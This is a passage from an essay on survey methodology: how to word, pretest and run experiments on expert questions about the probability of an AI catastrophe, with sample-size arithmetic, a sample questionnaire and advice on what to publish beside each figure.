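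Borrowing a formula from another subject could make matters worse. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a formula in which extreme forecasts push the true probability towards 50%, as when a candidate seems sure to win and supporters stay at home. If that formula applied to AI, publishing a correct estimate of 1% would raise the risk to 48%.

### What to tell respondents about their own answers

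Ord remarked that a forecast has to allow for whether people follow the forecaster's advice. A survey question could ask respondents to do the same for its results, but they would have to guess the result, how newspapers would report it and what governments would do next. It is simpler to ask for a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, and to say so:

> Answer as though nobody outside the research team will see this survey's results. Allow for everything else that may influence governments, companies and the public, including other people's warnings. Do not raise or lower your answer because of the effect you would like it to have.

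The last sentence is for respondents who hope to prompt action with a high figure or prevent alarm with a low one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also starts from the principle that experts should not use forecasts to manipulate events. An instruction can't stop a determined respondent, but it makes clear that the organisers want a forecast rather than advocacy.

For most surveys, leaving out the effect of publication should change the answers very little. One of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers could hardly have changed the overall result, let alone government policy. The effect could be larger for a small panel of famous scientists whose estimate was likely to make the news. The panel's organisers could ask separately how much publication would change the chance that society responds.

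The no-new-intervention figure needs less protection from the effects of publishing the forecast, because the question already fixes the response. In the example with one correct figure, it stays at 30% whatever the forecaster publishes. *Save 2050* recommends phrasing predictions as "if no action is taken, then ..." partly for this reason. Publication could still affect the danger in other ways, such as by convincing a government that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

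In a repeated survey, earlier results are already public and may have changed governments' plans. Respondents should account for those effects and leave out only any effect of the new results.

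## How can a wording be tested, and what would a full set of questions look like?

To find out what people assume about society's response, survey organisers can listen to a few of them as they answer a question. To measure how much those assumptions change the answers, they can give different wordings to large random groups and compare the results.

### Listening to people as they answer

In think-aloud pretesting, also called cognitive testing, trial respondents say what they take a question to mean and how they arrive at an answer. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes a typical test of a survey for programmers. Nine software engineers at Google read each question aloud, put it into their own words, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements. Eight engineers then tested a second group of questions. The researchers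 removed one question, added another and rewrote several more.

When testing a question about AI catastrophe, the interviewer shouldn't mention governments at first, because the respondent might not have been thinking about them. A neutral opening would be "Describe the future you are picturing". Once the respondent has given a probability, the interviewer can ask what governments and AI companies are doing in that future.

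AI Impacts used this method for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asking trial respondents to talk through the questions as they answered them. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others about the questions that were new that year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) says that, judging by the testing, some people may have thought "full automation of labour" required employers to adopt the technology, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. The published accounts don't mention asking testers what they assumed about how society would respond to the danger.

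The MIT Delphi study checked one such assumption, the meaning of "pragmatic mitigations", with its six think-aloud testers from AI research, policy and industry. Saeri and colleagues don't report a similar check of "business as usual". The testers also said $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, and the team raised it to $100 billion.

Six people can reveal a common misreading but may miss a rarer one. If one expert in ten misreads a question, there is a 47% chance that a group of six includes anyone who does (1 − 0.9⁶). Raising that chance to 90% takes 22 people. The comments in the main Delphi study showed that experts can also agree on the general meaning of a phrase and still picture quite different policies.

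### How people fill a gap in a question

People often use nearby questions to work out what an unclear one means. In a 1991 experiment, Strack, Schwarz and Wänke asked German students about an "educational contribution" that didn't exist. Students supported it more when the previous question was about state support for Swedish students than when it was about American tuition fees. They apparently took it for a grant in the first case and a fee in the second. Similarly, someone who has just answered several questions about AI regulation may assume a lot of regulation when estimating the risk of extinction.

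Experts also have to fill in what a question leaves out. When the Delphi study asked who was responsible for addressing risks to "AI welfare", Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. One expert, rating the risk that AI works less well for some groups, asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The expert's example was a statistical estimate of kidney function that causes some patients to miss out on transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, so the harm depends on what the estimate is compared with. A question about catastrophe that doesn't specify society's response leaves out a similar comparison.

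Some respondents may answer without assuming anything about how society would react. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes "satisficing", which means giving an answer that is just good enough, perhaps because the question takes effort or the respondent has lost interest. A person who quickly writes "5%" may have made no assumption about governments, and a researcher who later asks what they assumed should allow for that.

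### An experiment with four versions

A split-ballot test randomly gives respondents different wordings of a question. To measure the effect of the assumed reaction of society, organisers could use four versions with the same harm and end date.

| Version | What it adds to the plain question |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| No new intervention | An instruction to assume that nobody adds to the precautions in place on a stated date |
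| All things considered | An instruction to allow for anything society may do |
| Both | Both instructions, each with its own answer |

Unstated assumptions matter if the plain group's answers differ from the all-things-considered group's by more than chance would explain. Readers usually treat the answer to a plain question as a forecast, but this result would show that many respondents had not given one.

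Suppose that 60% of the no-new-intervention group and 50% of the all-things-considered group put the risk at 10% or more. If 50% of the plain group does too, its members probably gave all-things-considered forecasts, and leaving out the instruction did little harm. A share of 60% would suggest that they assumed no new intervention, and 55% would suggest a mixture of the two.

If the no-new-intervention and all-things-considered groups give much the same answers, either respondents expect new precautions to make little difference or they overlooked the instructions. The group that sees both questions can help distinguish these explanations, because people are less likely to overlook an instruction when they see it beside its opposite. However, seeing both may also encourage them to give different numbers. Organisers can check for this by putting the questions on separate pages, randomising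 their order and comparing each person's second answer with the answers of people who saw only that question.

In past experiments, some changes of wording affected AI researchers' answers, but others did not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents asked for the probability of human-level AI by fixed dates put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for dates at fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. In another test, adding an example about reducing bias to the definition of AI safety research made no detectable difference to how much priority respondents thought the research should have.

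Some organisers avoid such tests to keep their surveys short. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a survey of the American public, gives length as the reason for not comparing wordings systematically. But in this test, three of the four groups answer only one question each, so it adds almost nothing to the survey's length. Its main drawback is the number of people it needs.

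### How many people does it take?

Suppose organisers want to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who answer 10% or more. The starting point is realistic, because between 41% and 51% of researchers gave such answers to the 2023 extinction questions. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

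where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 = 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each group needs about 390 people and the whole experiment about 1,560.

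Smaller differences require far more people. Distinguishing 50% from 55%, as in the example of a mixed reading, takes about 1,560 people in each group. Testing several pairs of groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. To make three comparisons and keep that overall chance at 5%, organisers need about 520 people per group to detect the ten-point rise. They should choose their main comparison in advance and register it publicly, as the organisers of the 2023 survey did with their analysis.

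Few expert surveys are large enough. The table shows the smallest rise from 50% that each would have an 80% chance of detecting if it split its respondents equally among the four versions.

| Survey or panel | People | Per version | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2023 | 2,778 | 694 | 7.5 points |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2022 | 738 | 184 | 14 points |
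| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 339 | 85 | 21 points |
| MIT Delphi study | 272 | 68 | 23 points |

Even these figures are too favorable to the Delphi study, because each expert rated only some of the risks. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, which would leave 8 to 41 per version. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tested two framings of a forecasting question with groups of 269 and 248 AI researchers. Its groups of 385 and 377 members of the public came close to the required size.

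Researchers with a smaller panel could test only the plain and all-things-considered versions. With the 339-member panel, they could then detect a rise of about 15 points instead of 21. They could also ask every member for both figures, which takes fewer people because it compares each person's two answers. That would show how far apart the two figures are, but not how people read a plain question.

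A survey the size of the one in 2023 could run a full experiment. At that survey's response rate of 15%, organisers would need about 10,400 working email addresses to get 1,560 answers, and the 2023 organisers had 18,459. Paying each respondent $50, as in 2023, would cost $78,000.

### Asking what people assumed

A much easier option for an existing survey is to add a follow-up question about what respondents assumed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) nearly did this. After the extinction questions, it invited respondents to comment on how they had interpreted those questions and which considerations had been important. Both comments were optional, and neither prompt mentioned society's response. In 2023, only a random subset of respondents received such open questions.

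Researchers can start by reading the comments they already have. AI Impacts noticed from written answers that some respondents had harms other than literal extinction in mind, and a similar search could look for mentions of regulation, pauses or public pressure. It would miss people who made an assumption without mentioning it, so a multiple-choice question would be more informative:

> When you gave that probability, what were you supposing that governments, AI companies and the public would do about the risk?
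>
> - Nothing beyond the precautions in place today
> - Something more than today (please describe it)
> - I weighed several possibilities by how likely they were
> - I did not think about it

A question such as "Did you allow for new regulation?" would be worse, because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests. The last option is for people who settled for an answer that seemed good enough without thinking it through. Without that option, they would have to pick an assumption they never made.

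The main weakness is that people may come up with the assumption only after answering. Someone who wrote "5%" without thinking about governments may look for an explanation that fits the number, or choose the third option because it sounds careful. People can be sincerely wrong about their own reasoning. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the right-hand pair from a row of identical stockings. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

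Organisers can reduce the problem by asking the follow-up question immediately after the estimate. They can also measure it by asking the same question of people who were told what to assume. If 30% of those told to assume no new intervention say they weighed several possibilities, then either they ignored the instruction or their accounts of their own assumptions are unreliable. Either way, organisers should be cautious about what other respondents say they assumed.

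The follow-up also can't show how much an assumption changes the estimate. People who say they expected nothing new may give higher figures than those who weighed several possibilities, but that could be because they are more worried about the technology. Separating the effect of the assumption from the effect of worry requires assigning the assumptions at random.

### A full questionnaire

The following questions collect all the figures needed to make a forecast and to compare responses. Dates and thresholds can change to suit the survey.

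> 1. In this survey, a "catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period ending no later than 31 December 2050. It counts whether people use AI to do this or AI systems act on their own.
>
> 2. What is the probability of a catastrophe? Allow for anything that governments, AI companies or the public may do to prevent it. Give your own view, without moving it towards other people's estimates. Answer as though nobody outside the research team will see the results.
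>
> 3. Now suppose that nobody adds to the precautions in place on 1 December 2026 or drops any of them, however dangerous AI proves. Laws passed by that date take effect on schedule. What is the probability of a catastrophe? Again, give your own view.
>
> 4. Consider the precautions in force on 1 January 2032, or just before a catastrophe if one begins sooner. How likely is each of these possibilities? Your answers should add up to 100%.
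>
>    - No new response: precautions are no stronger than on 1 December 2026.
>    - Strong response: the United States, China and the European Union all forbid anyone to use a new leading AI model until government inspectors have tested and licensed it.
>    - Modest response: anything else.
>
> 5. Consider only the futures with no new response. In what percentage of them does a catastrophe happen? Answer the same question for a modest response and for a strong response. Allow for what each response suggests about how dangerous AI has proved.
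>
> 6. Your answers to questions 4 and 5 imply an overall probability of [calculated figure]. Your answer to question 2 was [earlier figure]. Would you like to change any of your answers?

The licensing rule and the baseline are shorter here than in the clauses drafted earlier. Organisers can put the longer versions behind a link or in a box below the question, and use think-aloud interviews to find out whether people read them.

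Suppose a respondent answers 12% to question 2 and 25% to question 3. The respondent then gives no new response a 30% chance, a modest response 50% and a strong response 20%, with risks of 22%, 12% and 4%. The calculated forecast is

0.30 × 22% + 0.50 × 12% + 0.20 × 4% = 13.4%.

This is close enough to 12% that rounding may explain the difference. The software could show question 6 only when the two figures differ by more than, say, a quarter of the direct answer. It shouldn't treat the difference between 25% and 22% as a mistake, because the answer to question 3 is an interventional probability and the answer to question 5 is a conditional one.

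Software should also catch simple errors while respondents can still correct them. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave at least one set of impossible answers, in which the chance that something had happened fell as time went on. The organisers removed those answers during analysis. Others wrote a calendar year such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years. For the questionnaire above, the software can check that the probabilities in question 4 add up to 100% and that nobody enters 0.05 when they mean 5%.

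#### Why the order matters

The plain forecast comes first because the later questions describe laws that respondents might not otherwise have considered. If question 4 came first, it could remind people that governments may act, and their forecasts would be harder to compare with those from other surveys. Question 2 mentions governments, but no particular law.

The order of the questions may still affect answers to question 3. A person who has just answered 12% may start from that number and raise it a little, or may exaggerate the difference because they think one is expected. Organisers of a large survey can reverse questions 2 and 3 for a random half of respondents and publish both sets of results. In a small panel, the halves would be too small to compare reliably, so keeping one order and reporting it makes more sense.

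Earlier questions in the survey can also affect the answers. In 2023, half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned human extinction. If a survey covers regulation as well as catastrophe, the safest place for question 2 is before the section on regulation.

#### Fatigue and dropout

The full questionnaire asks for eight numbers, and respondents have to imagine several different futures. Tired respondents may skip questions or take shortcuts, for example by giving the same risk for all three societal responses. Identical answers could also reflect a sincere belief that society's response makes no difference, so organisers shouldn't delete them. They can compare how often such answers occur when the questions come early and late in a survey.

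Long surveys don't always lose many people. The 2022 questionnaire listed an estimated median completion time of about 15 minutes. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 95% of respondents who answered at least one question finished the survey, and that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. One reason may be that most questions went to only a random fraction of respondents. By contrast, 21% of the Delphi study's experts did not complete all three rounds, although the software filled in their earlier answers.

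Dropout biases the result if the people who leave have different views from those who stay. AI Impacts calculated a worst case for its own survey by assuming that the 5% of respondents who left were the least worried. The true median would then be at about the 47th percentile of the remaining answers, which was the same as the reported median of 5%. If a survey lost 21% of its respondents, the same assumption would put the true median at about the 37th percentile, which could be much lower than the reported median.

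In a split-ballot test, dropout can also make the groups less comparable. If impatient people quit when they see a long clause, those who answer that version will be more patient, on average, than those who answer the plain one. Organisers should therefore report how many people saw each version and how many answered it.

### A version with two questions

Many surveys have room for only a question or two about catastrophe. They can use this shorter version:

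> 1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI will have killed at least a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period? Allow for anything that governments, AI companies or the public may do to prevent it.
>
> 2. What would the probability be if nobody added to the precautions in place on 1 December 2026 or dropped any of them, however dangerous AI proved?

If there is room for a third question, the most useful one to add asks for the risk if a defined strong response happens, which would separate the fatalist from the cynic in the earlier example. If there is room for only one question, it should ask for the forecast, because most readers will take a single number to be a forecast.

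### What to publish beside each number

Anyone reporting a percentage should always state its response assumption, even in a headline or an abstract. If the question didn't specify one, they should say so rather than guess what respondents had in mind. The table lists what else readers need.

| What to publish | What it allows readers to check |
|---|---|
| Full wording, including definitions and instructions | Which harm, period and response the answer covers |
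| Dates of the survey and of the baseline precautions | Which laws, incidents and test results people could have known about |
| Earlier questions, and the order of the figures | Whether something suggested an assumption |
| Who received the question, how many saw it and how many answered | Whether dropout could have changed the result |
| Median, mean and spread | Whether respondents agreed or a few high answers raised the average |
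| Answers that the organisers removed, and why | Whether the exclusions affected the result |
| Answers before and after the consistency check | How much the check itself changed them |

The spread of answers is often more informative than the median, though it is easy to leave out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the number of respondents, mean, standard deviation, median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) for each extinction wording. For the loss-of-control version in 2023, the median was 10% and the interquartile range was 29 percentage points. Someone who saw only the median might think researchers roughly agreed.

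For the questionnaire above, a short summary with invented results might read:

> AI researchers' median probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2050 was 12%, allowing for any response from society (the middle half of answers ranged from 3% to 30%). Their median was 25% when they assumed that nobody adds to or drops the precautions in place on 1 December 2026 (the middle half ranged from 8% to 50%). In March 2027, 401 of the 420 researchers who saw both questions answered them.

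To report the typical respondent's view of how much new precautions would help, organisers should subtract one answer from the other for each person and publish the median of the differences. The summary should not present the 13-point difference between the two medians as this figure, because different people may be in the middle for each question.
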